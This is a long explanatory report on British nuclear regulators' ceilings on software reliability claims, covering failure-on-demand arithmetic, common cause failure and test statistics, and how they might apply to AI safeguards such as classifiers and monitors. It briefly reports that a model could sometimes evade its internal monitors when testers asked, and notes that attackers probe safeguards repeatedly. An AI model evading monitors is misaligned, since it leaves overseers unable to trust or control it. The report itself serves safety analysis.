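# Ceilings on reliability claims for AI safeguards: the nuclear model and where it fails

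## Safety cases, failure on demand and AI safeguards

A reliability ceiling is a regulator's limit on how reliable a company may claim a safety system is. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects nuclear sites in Great Britain, applies such limits to safety systems that run on software. In its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the best figure an operator can justify for any single such system is one failure in every 10,000 occasions on which it has to act. AI developers now put safeguards around their models, and many of these safeguards are AI models too. Whether regulators should cap the reliability claims developers make for these safeguards is an open question.

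A reactor trip system measures a quantity such as coolant temperature and shuts the reactor down when the reading passes a set point. It may have to do so about once a year. A classifier is an AI model that sorts the requests people send to a chatbot and blocks the ones that look dangerous, such as a request for help in culturing a pathogen. On a popular service, it screens millions of requests a day. Both systems are meant to intervene when something has gone wrong, and the same terms can describe both, but the calculations give very different results and some of the terms fit the classifier badly.

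### The safety case and the basic sum

A British nuclear site licence requires the operator to produce a safety case. ONR's *Safety cases* defines this as "a structured argument, supported by evidence" that justifies nuclear safety at each stage of an installation's life. The operator writes and owns the case. Its top level consists of claims, such as that the reactor will shut down if the coolant overheats. Arguments support the claims, for instance that the sensors cover every way in which the coolant can overheat and that the logic is right. Evidence such as design documents and test records supports the arguments. ONR also expects the operator to point out where the case is weak or optimistic.

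Much of the case concerns safety systems, meaning systems that act in response to a fault. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) gives the example of the net under a tightrope walker, which could be removed without changing the walk. A demand is an occasion on which the system has to act, such as an overheating reactor for the trip system or a harmful request for the classifier. Harmful requests are a small fraction of all requests. If a service handles a million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the classifier faces 100 demands a day. The other 999,900 requests only test whether it lets harmless requests through.

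The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a protective system fails to act when it is needed. A smaller number is a stronger claim. The basic sum is a multiplication:

frequency of unprotected events = demand frequency × pfd

A pfd that sounds excellent for a system that acts once a year can be mediocre for one that acts a hundred times a day. With one demand a year and a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the reactor overheats without a trip once in 10,000 years on average. With the same pfd and 36,500 demands a year, the classifier lets through about 3.7 harmful requests a year. To match the reactor's failure rate, it would need a pfd of roughly 3 in a billion. The traffic figures are illustrative, and a missed request is far less serious than an unprotected reactor fault, because an answer to a dangerous question is still several steps away from any harm.

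Regulators usually work backwards from a safety target, the maximum frequency of harm allowed for the whole system, to the pfd that the protection must achieve. ONR's inspectors imagine the plant without any safety systems (the "unprotected plant") and ask how bad the accident would be and how often the fault would occur. They then compare the result with the target to find the required pfd. If a fault occurs once in ten years and the target is one accident in a million years, the protection needs a pfd of 1 in 100,000. ONR would not accept a claim of such a low pfd for one computer-based system, so the operator would have to add other protection or make the fault rarer.

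It is easy to understate the demand frequency, even by accident. Several different faults may require the same protection, and ONR tells inspectors to check that the operator has added up their frequencies. Otherwise a company can divide one common fault into many narrow ones, each rare enough to ignore, a practice ONR calls "salami slicing". An AI developer could do the same by counting dangerous requests separately for each pathogen.

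Reliability credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case may count for one protective system. A system with an accepted pfd of 1 in 10,000 gets credit for cutting the frequency of accidents 10,000-fold. Credit can differ from true reliability, and ONR wants operators to rely on a system less than they could, by a margin that widens as knowledge of its true reliability gets poorer. A ceiling limits only the credit. If a system is better than the ceiling, the plant still gets the benefit, but the operator cannot use the extra reliability to justify leaving out some other protection.

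This calculation leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every request would have a pfd of zero but be useless to customers. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. Reactor operators face the same trade-off. ONR notes that too many needless trips can become a safety concern, partly because staff stop believing that a trip signals a real problem.

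### Random failure, systematic failure and shared causes

The usual remedy for random hardware failures, such as stuck relays and broken wires, is redundancy, which means installing a second copy. If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 100, and they fail independently, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000.

A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design, and it recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Suppose a programmer enters the set point of the trip system in the wrong units. Every copy of the program then has the same wrong set point and monitors the same temperature, so they all fail to trip at the same time, and two channels are no better than one. ONR notes that redundant copies of software in general may receive the same input values, and will then execute the same faulty path through the code. Periodic testing of the equipment does not help much either, because it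 finds parts that have broken since the last test, and the program was wrong from the start.

If a program fails on an input, it will fail every time it receives that input in the same state. Chance enters through which inputs turn up. A probability of failure on demand (pfd) for software therefore applies to a particular mix of demands, which engineers call the operational profile, and the same program can have different pfds on different reactors.

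The same applies to learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. If a developer runs a classifier on a thousand servers, every copy has the same trained parameters and therefore the same weaknesses. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The underlying weakness is still systematic, even though the failures can look random. A request that has got past one copy is much more likely than average to get past another.

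The remedy for systematic failure is diversity, which means using different designs or technologies for the same protective task so that they are less likely to fail together. An operator might pair a computer that monitors temperature with hard-wired relays that monitor pressure. In ONR's words, "Redundancy defends against random but not systematic faults, and diversity defends against both." In its guide to computer-based systems, ONR looks for differences between diverse programs in the programming language, support software, design and even staff. Any overlap should reduce a claim of very high reliability that rests on diversity. Two AI classifiers that one team had trained on the same examples would have only a weak claim to diversity by that standard.

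When several protective systems fail from one shared cause, engineers speak of a common cause failure. The cause may be a design error, but it can also be a fire, a flood or a maintenance crew that makes the same mistake on every channel. Even a small amount of this ruins the arithmetic of redundancy. Take the two channels that each fail on 1 demand in 100, and suppose that a tenth of those failures come from causes that disable every channel at once. (Engineers call this share the beta factor.) The chance that both fail is then

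0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 1 in 900, when simple multiplication promised 1 in 10,000. A third copy hardly changes anything, because the first term, the shared one, stays at 1 in 1,000 however many copies the operator buys. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, puts the same thing as a rule: the possibility of common cause failure limits overall reliability, and the number of redundant channels does not.

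Layered defences are several safeguards used together, so that harm occurs only if they all fail. The nuclear industry calls this defence in depth, and the draft principles describe five levels of it: sound design that prevents trouble, controls that catch abnormal operation early, safety systems that deal with faults, measures for severe accidents, and emergency response on and off the site. The levels should be independent of one another, but only "where possible".

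### What AI developers put around a model

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop an AI model from causing harm. The main kinds are these.

| Safeguard | How it works | Learned component? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model itself to turn down harmful requests. | Yes, and part of the model |
| Input classifier | A separate model checks each request before the main model answers. | Yes |
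| Output classifier | A separate model checks the answer before the user sees it. | Yes |
| Activation classifier | A small model examines the main model's internal numerical state as it works, looking for signs of misuse. | Yes |
| Monitor | A program, often another language model, follows what the model does over a task and raises an alarm. | Usually |
| Human review | Staff read flagged conversations and decide what to do. | No, but a learned component often picks what they read |
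| Account controls | The developer vets customers for risky uses and bans abusers. | No |

Developers combine several safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI said its protections against cyber abuse included refusals trained into the model, system-level safety classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption. It added activation classifiers for GPT-5.6. For its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, it also added a monitor that checks every external use involving tools for misbehavior by the model itself.

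This is nominally defence in depth, but the layers do different jobs. Refusals and blocking classifiers can stop a harmful answer. Offline detection happens after the answer has gone out, so it does not lower the chance that the first one reaches the user. It can lead to a ban and limit what the user does next, which in nuclear terms is mitigation.

Not all AI safeguards are separate from the model they guard. Classifiers come close. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that keep it from certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and at least these are separate from the model. Refusal training, however, shapes the model itself. ONR gives a safety system no credit where the operator cannot show that it is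 independent of the fault it guards against, for example because it is part of the control system whose failure starts the accident. A developer could reply that a malicious user is independent enough of the model. But if the fault is misconduct by the model, its trained-in good behaviour has already failed, and it is hard to see how that behaviour could also count as protection.

Monitors are separate from the model, but the model may be able to evade them. OpenAI reported that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to. Designers of reactor trip systems don't face this problem, because coolant can't deliberately disguise its temperature.

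### The question of a ceiling

Suppose a developer tests such a stack of safeguards heavily and finds very few failures. A regulator would have to decide whether the safety case can claim whatever pfd the tests seem to support, or whether to cap the claim regardless of the results. Within a week of publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A ceiling would turn that kind of caution into a numerical limit on what the safety case can claim.

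The question comes up in two quite different settings. The first is a learned component inside a plant or vehicle, such as a neural network that estimates the temperature somewhere no sensor can reach, or one that detects pedestrians and triggers the brakes. The nuclear vocabulary fits fairly well here because the component has a narrow task, engineers can define a demand, and the demands come mostly from physical conditions and traffic. For a trip system with a learned component, ONR's existing guidance on complex and programmable systems is the natural starting point, and the dispute is over how much credit to give the learned component.

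The other is a safeguard around a general-purpose AI model. It has to recognise harm across almost any subject, and even the developer may not be able to say exactly which requests count as demands. Many demands come from people looking for an input that defeats the safeguard, who can try again after each failed attempt. Developers also replace the underlying model every few months, so by the time a regulator sees a test result, the system tested may no longer exist.

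## What the British nuclear ceilings say

The nuclear industry calls a reliability ceiling a "claim limit", but the term covers several rules that work differently. ONR's guide to computer-based safety systems contains four of them, so a regulator who wanted to copy the nuclear ceiling for AI would first have to decide which rule to copy.

A hypothetical plant helps to compare ONR's limits. Its pump cools a tank of radioactive liquid and fails once a year. A computer monitors the temperature and starts a backup pump when the main one stops.

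### The four limits

By default, ONR assigns a system that contains software a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 3 in 10 until the operator justifies a better figure. It does the same for chips whose circuits engineers specify in code, because these are about as complex as software. With a pfd of 3 in 10, the tank would lose its cooling three times in ten years instead of ten, which is hardly any protection. ONR uses the figure as a threshold for requiring a full justification. The weakest grade in IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, starts at a pfd of 1 in 10, and ONR wanted claims of about that size to clearly need one. A control system that runs all the time has no separate demands, so its threshold is 0.3 dangerous failures a year.

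Beyond the default, the most an operator can claim depends on how much the plant relies on the system. ONR sorts safety functions into three categories. Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) then classifies equipment by the functions it delivers.

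| Class | Role of the equipment | Starting pfd | Limit on the pfd | Methods ONR first expects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A principal means of delivering a Category A function | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 |
| 2 | A significant contributor to a Category A function, or a principal means of delivering a Category B function | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| 3 | Any other contributor to a categorised function | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | SIL 1 |

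A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 in IEC 61508, and higher grades require more demanding design and checking methods. The starting pfd is the figure ONR would initially accept for a system of a given class. The limit is the lowest pfd it will accept when the safety case meets all the criteria.

If the computer at the tank were in class 2, its claim would start at 1 in 100, which means the tank would go uncooled once a century. To claim 1 in 1,000, the operator would need a hardware analysis that reaches that figure and a strong case for the software. A class 3 system might move from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 if the operator rigorously applied the full range of SIL 1 methods and added suitable ones from SIL 2. A class 1 system has no room for a stronger claim. ONR asks for SIL 4 methods, the highest grade, but gives credit only for a pfd of 1 in 10,000, the weak end of the SIL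 4 range in IEC 61508 (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000).

Another limit applies to groups of minor systems. Plants have many computers that ONR calls "safety-related", which do an operational job, such as controlling a flow, and also make accidents less likely. Suppose three control computers could each detect the failed pump and respond, and the operator claims the default failure probability of 3 in 10 for each. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.027, so the main protection would be needed only once in 37 years.

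That would change what the operator has to build. Suppose the safety target allows one uncooled tank in 10,000 years. Without the three control computers, the main protection needs a pfd of 1 in 10,000, which requires a class 1 system. With them, it needs only 1 in 270, well within the range for class 2. The operator would have avoided building a class 1 system by counting three computers that it never had to justify.

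ONR therefore allows about 1 in 10 for all such systems together in any one accident sequence, partly because engineers find it hard to tell whether the systems' software shares a fault. In the example, the main protection would then still need 1 in 1,000. If an operator wants more credit for the group, inspectors consider treating each system in it as a full safety system, with all the work that involves.

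The last limit is the 1 in 10,000 for any single computer-based safety system. It adds to the class table by treating four copies of a computer inside one system as one system, with one limit. It is a stricter version of ONR's general limit for common cause failure, which covers all equipment. Under that general limit, the best supportable claim for a simple system is 1 in 100,000, and ONR says that a complex or novel system may need a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. When an operator has to add a second system to claim better than the computer limit of 1 in 10,000, ONR currently expects the second system to use simple hardware.

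The guide sets a similar but smaller limit on claims about software that looks for faults in the hardware it runs on. Operators want credit for the faults this software finds, but ONR tells inspectors to reject any claim that it finds 100% of them, since nobody could be highly confident of that in a complex system.

### How an operator earns credit

To claim anything better than 3 in 10, an operator needs two bodies of evidence, which ONR calls "legs". One is about how the supplier made the system, and the other is about what independent examiners found. ONR can ask less of one leg if the other is strong, but both have to be sound.

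ONR calls the first leg production excellence. The supplier should follow accepted standards for safety software, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check each stage of production and then check the whole system against its specification. For class 1, they should come from a separate department, ideally with different managers. For classes 2 and 3, they only need to have taken no part in the work they are checking. After installation, the operator has to show that the system works with the actual plant. For a class 1 reactor safety system, ONR gives the example of a 12-month on-site test before the plant starts using radioactive material.

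In the other leg, independent confidence building, a team independent of the supplier examines the finished software, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. Much of this is static analysis, in which engineers study the source code without running it. A design review may be enough for class 3. For class 2, engineers may also trace the flow of control and data through the program, and for class 1 ONR expects formal inspections and checks for errors that would appear only while the program runs. Class 1 also requires either the supplier or the independent team to check the machine code that the processor executes. They translate it back into a form they can compare with the specification, in case something unwanted was introduced along the way.

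Commercial products are harder to assess because their makers may not want to hand over the code. Whatever the class, ONR expects the operator to make reasonable efforts to get the code and to explain why if it can't. For a class 3 claim of 1 in 10, the lowest on the scale, published reports from an accredited test house may be enough to support the production leg.

When the independent team finds many faults, ONR treats them as evidence about the process that produced them, so correcting the faults is not enough to restore the claim. The operator also has to review that process and establish that there are no similar mistakes elsewhere in the program. The team then has to repeat enough of its checks on the corrected system. If an assessment reveals a weakness in production itself, the operator can compensate with extra work aimed at that weakness, but it cannot count the same work again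 as independent checking.

Very little of this evidence is numerical. ONR quotes IEC 61513, the international standard for nuclear control systems, which describes software reliability as "usually a qualitative measure". Inspectors look mainly at how the supplier built the software, how complex the design is, how thorough the checks were and how the system has performed in use. ONR also recommends statistical testing, in which engineers run the system on a large random sample of realistic demands, but as support for the other evidence. The software part of a pfd is therefore closer to a grade than a measurement. Two systems rated at 1 in 1,000 have satisfied inspectors to the same standard, but that figure need not come from observed failures.

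### High-confidence claims and best estimates

All these limits apply to what ONR calls "high confidence" claims. An operator who backs a figure with statistics should be 95 to 99% confident that the true pfd is no worse. A best estimate uses 50% confidence, so the true pfd is about as likely to be worse as better. About 46,000 tests without a failure support a pfd of 1 in 10,000 at 99% confidence, while the same tests support a best estimate of about 1 in 66,000.

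Operators use best estimates in probabilistic safety analysis, a model that combines the frequencies of the many accident sequences a plant could suffer. If every figure included a safety margin, the total would be far too high. The model would also rank the risks wrongly, because the systems with the least evidence would get the widest margins and so look the most dangerous.

In particular circumstances, ONR may accept a best estimate better than 1 in 10,000, but only for this analysis. Inspectors still examine the argument behind the estimate. They also keep the 1 in 10,000 limit when they assess the control system itself, so an operator can correctly use two different figures for the same computer.

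The separation is not perfect, because operators also use probabilistic analysis to help classify systems and set their reliability targets. An optimistic best estimate for one system could therefore make another look less important than it is and reduce the work the operator has to do on it. ONR guards against this by still requiring the case for each computer-based system to rest on the conservative figure.

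### What kind of limit this is

A safety target depends on the harm an accident could do, whereas a ceiling depends on the state of the evidence about a technology. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is the same whatever reliability a plant needs from its computer. If the plant needs 1 in 200, the limit makes no difference, but if it needs 1 in a million, the design has to change. An inspector may believe that a system is better than the limit, so the limit is not an estimate of the system's reliability either.

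A ceiling does not ban computers. An operator may install one even with no evidence of its reliability, provided the rest of the plant can support the safety case. The closest thing to a ban in the guide is a rule about diversity. If several different systems protect a Category A function and one of them is computer-based, ONR wants at least one of the others not to be. It also expects operators to justify using a computer in the first place.

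The limits are guidance and do not appear in the law. ONR's *Technical assessment guides (TAGs)* explains that inspectors use the guides at their discretion. ONR writes them mainly for its own staff and publishes them partly so that operators know what to expect. The law requires operators to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. An operator that claimed 1 in 100,000 for a computer would not break any rule, but it would have to persuade the inspectors. Because ONR grants the licences and permissions that a nuclear site needs, the guidance is much stronger in practice than its legal status suggests.

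ONR says that future advances in software engineering could allow an adequate case for a better figure, which inspectors would then have to assess. The wording refers to techniques and does not mention a longer test run on one product. ONR is somewhat more open to data for common cause failure in general, where it accepts that accumulating good data, with better ways to analyse it, could in exceptional circumstances support a claim beyond the usual limit.

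The second issue of the ONR guide, from February 2008, already had an appendix on software reliability claims. Other bodies also think that such claims need a limit. For the present figure, ONR cites an official British study group that reported in 1998, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, a joint position of several countries' nuclear regulators, and an international standard.

### The revision under way in 2026

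The current guide is issue 7, from December 2023, which made no technical changes to issue 6. Its next major review was due in December 2026, and no later issue had appeared by the start of that month. The guide does not expire on its review date, which ONR can postpone. In December 2024, for example, ONR moved the review of its companion guide on safety systems to 2025 to allow time for consultation.

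The principles above the guide are closer to changing. ONR (2025) announced a review of them in September 2025 and planned to publish the result the following summer, but in July 2026 it opened a public consultation on a draft instead. According to ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026), responses were due by 18 September and the final version was expected in December. The final version had not been published by the start of the month, so the 2014 edition, with its minor revisions of January 2020, was still in force.

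The draft contains fewer numbers. Its principle on common cause failure no longer includes the general limit of 1 in 100,000. Its principle on software still calls for good production and independent assessment, but it gives no figure and no longer recommends statistical testing. ONR (2026) also replaces "computer-based" with "programmable" in the name of these systems, to recognise that some depend on programmable chips.

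If ONR adopts the draft unchanged, the guide will be the only basis for the 1 in 10,000 limit. ONR will also have to revise the guide to some extent, because the guide cites numbered principles that the draft replaces. The consultation document describes a general move of detail out of the principles, and a number like this belongs in a guide for specialists, so its absence from the draft doesn't mean that ONR has abandoned the limit.

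There is also some pressure to make the rules less prescriptive. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) links the revision to a taskforce that the Prime Minister commissioned, which found British nuclear regulation too complex and not proportionate enough. The taskforce wanted a return to a system that sets goals without prescribing how to meet them. A fixed cap on reliability claims is an obvious candidate for removal, although an operator can already argue against it case by case.

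### Limits in other fields

Refineries and chemical plants follow IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instruments, which has a rule close to ONR's for minor systems. The ordinary control system that runs such a plant can also prevent some accidents, and a company may want credit for that. The standard lets it claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk, or a pfd of 1 in 10, for a layer of protection in that system, and restricts how many of these layers it may count in one accident sequence. To claim more, the company has to build the equipment as a safety system.

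Nuclear analysts put similar limits on claims about human reliability. An accident sequence may involve several human actions, and if an analyst multiplies together a small error probability for each, the product soon becomes very small. That product is implausible because the errors may not be independent, since the same tired crew may be doing every action from the same misleading display. British analysts use "human performance limiting values" to prevent this. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on good practice suggests about 1 in 100,000 as the lowest combined probability for all the human errors in one sequence, unless the analyst can justify a lower one. Regulators also limit reliance on people without using probabilities. In its draft principles, ONR expects a power reactor to need no human action to deliver a critical safety function for roughly the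 first 30 minutes after a fault, unless the operator justifies an exception.

Civil aviation goes further than a ceiling and assigns software no failure probability. Under the DO-178C standard, manufacturers develop aircraft software to one of five levels, depending on how bad a failure would be. The highest level requires the most checking, and software that meets it can go into a system whose failure could destroy the aircraft. But the level does not imply a failure rate, and engineers may not use it to derive one for the safety calculation. They do include failure rates for parts such as pumps and relays.

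Aviation and nuclear regulators both rely more on the quality of the work than on failure counts, but they treat software differently in their calculations. An aircraft safety calculation often includes failure rates for the hardware and none for the software, which is numerically the same as assuming that the software never fails. The nuclear figure of 1 in 10,000 is largely a judgement presented as a statistic, but nuclear operators at least have to plan for the software to fail.

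## Why a regulator would refuse credit that tests seem to support

Suppose an operator's computer-based trip system shuts the reactor down in every one of half a million simulated faults. Standard statistics would support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) slightly better than 1 in 100,000. ONR's limit would still hold the claim to 1 in 10,000, so the operator would get credit for about a tenth of the risk reduction that the tests seem to support.

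A regulator could give four reasons for refusing credit that tests seem to support. Nobody can run enough tests to support very strong claims. Tests count as evidence only under conditions that are hard to meet. The argument that connects the tests to the claim may be wrong. Finally, an assessor can hold to a fixed number more easily than to a judgement. Much of this reasoning comes from researchers working with Bev Littlewood, a software engineering professor who chaired the official study group that reported in 1998.

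### How many tests a claim needs

If a system's pfd is p, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers choose n so that a system as bad as p would probably fail at least once:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − confidence

For small p, this gives

n ≈ −ln(1 − confidence) / p

The numerator of the fraction is about 4.6 at 99% confidence and about 0.69 at 50%. For a pfd of 1 in 10,000, 99% confidence therefore requires about 46,000 clean tests, which is ONR's figure, while 50% confidence requires about 7,000. Each tenfold reduction in the claimed pfd requires ten times as many tests.

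Whether that is practical depends on how long each test takes. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) reports that the test rig for the main protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed about five minutes per test.

| Claimed pfd | Clean tests at 50% confidence | Clean tests at 99% confidence | Time for the 99% tests on one such rig |
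| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 460 | 1.6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 690 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in a million | 690,000 | 4.6 million | 44 years |

The study group thought that testing might justify claiming a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 for a protection system, at considerable expense, but could not justify claims orders of magnitude stronger.

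The system also has to be much better than the claim to be likely to pass. With a pfd of exactly 1 in 10,000, it would pass all 46,000 tests only 1% of the time. To have a 90% chance, it would need a pfd of about 1 in 440,000. The formula can be extended to allow for failures, so that one failure in about 66,000 tests supports the same claim, but ONR expects the supplier to correct any fault that testing reveals and then retest. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that any change to the software restarts the count unless someone can justify keeping the earlier results.

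An obvious objection is that the figure of five minutes per test comes from one rig in the 1990s. A hundred such rigs could run 460,000 tests in 16 days. An AI classifier that takes a tenth of a second per request could process 4.6 million test requests in about five days on a single machine. Demands also accumulate quickly in real use. A classifier that receives 100 harmful requests a day would receive 46,000 in 15 months, although the developer would have to find out which ones it missed.

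So a shortage of testing time can't justify a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for AI safeguards, though it still matters for extreme claims. Some aircraft systems have a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without such a failure, or about 500,000 years for one aircraft. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) accept that aircraft software may well have reached such levels, judging by its record in service. But they argue that nobody could have shown this before the aircraft flew, which is when a regulator has to decide.

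To match the reactor's failure rate, that classifier would need a pfd of about 3 in a billion, and showing this would take more than 1.5 billion tests without a failure. A thousand machines could run them in two days, but the developer would first have to find that many realistic dangerous requests.

### Which tests count

The formula works only if the testers draw demands at random from the operational profile, so that each kind of demand turns up as often as in real use. If the testers overlook a kind of fault that causes 1 in every 1,000 real demands, the system may fail on all of those demands. Its true pfd could then be 1 in 1,000, however many tests it passes on the other kinds.

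Reactor engineers understand the possible demands and their frequencies well, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that software engineers often misjudge which combinations of inputs can occur at all. The first Ariane 5 rocket failed when software from Ariane 4 met launch conditions that its designers had not planned for. Statisticians can allow for some mismatch between the test profile and the real one. A 2017 method by Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo, listed in the *Research papers* of the British safety consultancy Adelard, calculates what the tests still support despite the mismatch. Engineers who use it still need some idea of how uncertain the profile is.

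The tests must also be independent, which for ONR means that the system starts each one in the same state. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a counter every time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. It would pass 65,535 tests in a row, well over the 46,000 needed, and fail the next. They conclude that most software has no constant probability of failure for testers to measure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that such examples violate the conditions for using this kind of statistics. Littlewood and Strigini respond to a similar example, a program that fails on certain dates. They call the poor sampling "a textbook mistake" and say it is no reason to give up on statistics.

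The defenders are right about the mathematics, but the counter shows how easily a careful tester could make the mistake. Testers who restarted the program before every test would satisfy the independence condition, but the counter would never get high enough to cause a failure. In a plant where nobody restarts the program, the counter would eventually get that high. Testers therefore have to sample the program's possible internal states as well as its inputs.

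Tests can also lose independence when many of them are variations on a few ideas. Suppose a team writes 500 dangerous requests and words each one 92 ways, for a total of 46,000 tests. If the classifier tends to catch or miss all the versions of a request together, the team has roughly 500 tests' worth of evidence, which supports a pfd of about 1 in 110.

Finally, someone or something has to judge correctly whether the system passed each test. Engineers call this judge an oracle, and ONR says that building one can be a challenge. For a trip system, the oracle mainly has to check that the shutdown signal came in time. For an AI safeguard, it may have to decide whether a long answer would really help someone make a weapon, and experts could disagree about that. If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, 46,000 apparently clean tests support a claim of 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 10,000.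 An oracle that always misses one kind of failure is much worse, because no number of tests would reveal that kind.

Engineers can meet these conditions in a favourable case. After Sizewell B was licensed, they ran representative tests on its main protection system, and the results supported a pfd of 1 in 1,000 at high confidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the statistics suit a reactor because demands may come a year apart, so the outcome of one should not affect the next, and because there are good reasons to expect the pfd to stay about the same for some time. The conditions therefore justify refusing credit to an operator who has not met them, but not capping the claims of one who has. An AI developer will find them far harder to meet, since attackers choose their inputs to get past the safeguard.

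### When the argument itself is wrong

Even an operator who thinks it has met the conditions may be mistaken. Assessors often deal with this kind of doubt by claiming less than they believe. The main protection system at Sizewell B was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for the simpler hardware system that backed it up. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out when it is sound to claim less in this way. It reports that some of the reasoning at the time was roughly that, if assessors were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000, they could treat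 a claim of only 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Suppose an assessor believes, with probability 1 − x, that the pfd is no worse than y, and will not say anything more precise. The assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand is then the average of all the possible pfds, weighted by how strongly the assessor believes in each. Now take the worst case. If the belief is right, the pfd is exactly y, and if it is wrong, the system fails every time. The chance of failure is then at most

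(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose an assessor has a doubt x of 0.01 that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no worse than a y of 0.0001. If the system is assumed to fail every time when that claim is wrong, the overall probability of failure is about 0.0101, or 1 in 99. Almost all of this comes from the doubt, so making the system ten times better would hardly change the result, while halving the doubt would nearly halve it. To use 1 in 1,000 as the overall probability, an assessor who believes the pfd is 1 in 10,000 would need to be 99.91% sure of it. To use 1 in 10,000, the assessor's doubt would have to be smaller than 1 in 10,000, however good the system seemed.

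(The doubt x is a degree of belief. The 99% confidence in the test formula means something slightly different, namely that a worse system would have failed at least one test at least 99% of the time.)

The bound looks far too pessimistic, since nobody thinks a trip system might fail every time, and a single success would rule out that possibility. Bishop and colleagues agree that the bound is too harsh to be useful by itself, and they show how it changes as the system handles demands without failing. In the example above, their formula lowers the bound from 1 in 99 to about 1 in 5,800 after only 50 demands without a failure. If this were the only consideration, doubt would not justify a ceiling.

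However, the calculation assumes that those 50 demands are representative and that the oracle is perfect, and an assessor is likely to doubt both assumptions. Running more tests on the same rig does not remove a doubt about the rig. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the test profile is badly wrong, and that the pfd is 1 in 10,000 if it is right. The overall chance of failure then depends on how high the pfd could be on real demands if the profile is wrong. If it could be 1 in 100, the overall figure is about 1 in 5,000, which is a small loss. If it could be 1 in 10, the overall figure is about 1 in 900.

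This gives ONR a good reason to demand evidence about how the supplier built the software as well as test results. After years of strict production and independent checks of the code, it is hard to believe that a trip system would miss one real fault in ten, even if the testers had the profile wrong. The developer of a learned safeguard has much less evidence of that kind, so the same 1% of doubt does more to limit the reliability it can claim.

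The analysis by Bishop and colleagues also has a ceiling. However many clean demands the system handles, the bound never falls below y, because the assessor has said nothing about how much better than y the system might be. They think this too is over-pessimistic, since most experts would accept almost any claim after enough clean demands. If the assessor allows some chance that the program has no faults at all, the bound keeps falling as clean demands accumulate. An assessor might reasonably believe there is such a chance for a short program with a mathematical proof behind it. *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies how that belief should change as the program keeps working. The belief isn't plausible for a large neural network that screens requests on any subject.

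### Whether the limit has to be a fixed number

The reasons so far support an inspector's refusing credit in a particular case. A good inspector could weigh them for each system and arrive at different figures. To justify a number fixed in advance, a regulator has to argue that assessors resist pressure better when they can point to a rule.

The evidence for this is thin. Littlewood and colleagues say that the subjective element in software assessment "may make it more difficult for an assessor to resist any pressure". They give no data, and they use the remark to argue for independent assessors, which is a different remedy. They also observe that the more expensive a safety measure is, the more tempted operators are to argue that it is not reasonably practicable. The pressure is therefore probably strongest where the credit is worth most.

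Sizewell B can support arguments both for and against a fixed limit. The experts there settled on a more cautious figure than the 1 in 10,000 limit would have given, which suggests that assessors can resist granting too much credit even without a rule. But the people involved also disagreed about whether the operator should run statistical tests to gain more confidence in the 1 in 1,000 figure, and the study group found no objective basis for settling that question, whereas a fixed rule would have settled it.

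A more recent research report, commissioned by ONR, describes how nuclear operators represent software in their risk models. At a 2022 workshop covered in the report, ONR's control system inspectors worried that allowing more optimistic software figures into these models could become a "back door" for weaker claims in the main safety case. The report also describes a common practice among operators, who enter cautious figures for software and then lower the ones that cause problems. A fixed limit could prevent this sort of drift, in which only the inconvenient numbers are corrected. Still, this is the opinion of people who work with the rule, and nobody in the report compares the rule with an alternative, so the claim that rules resist pressure better is plausible but unproven.

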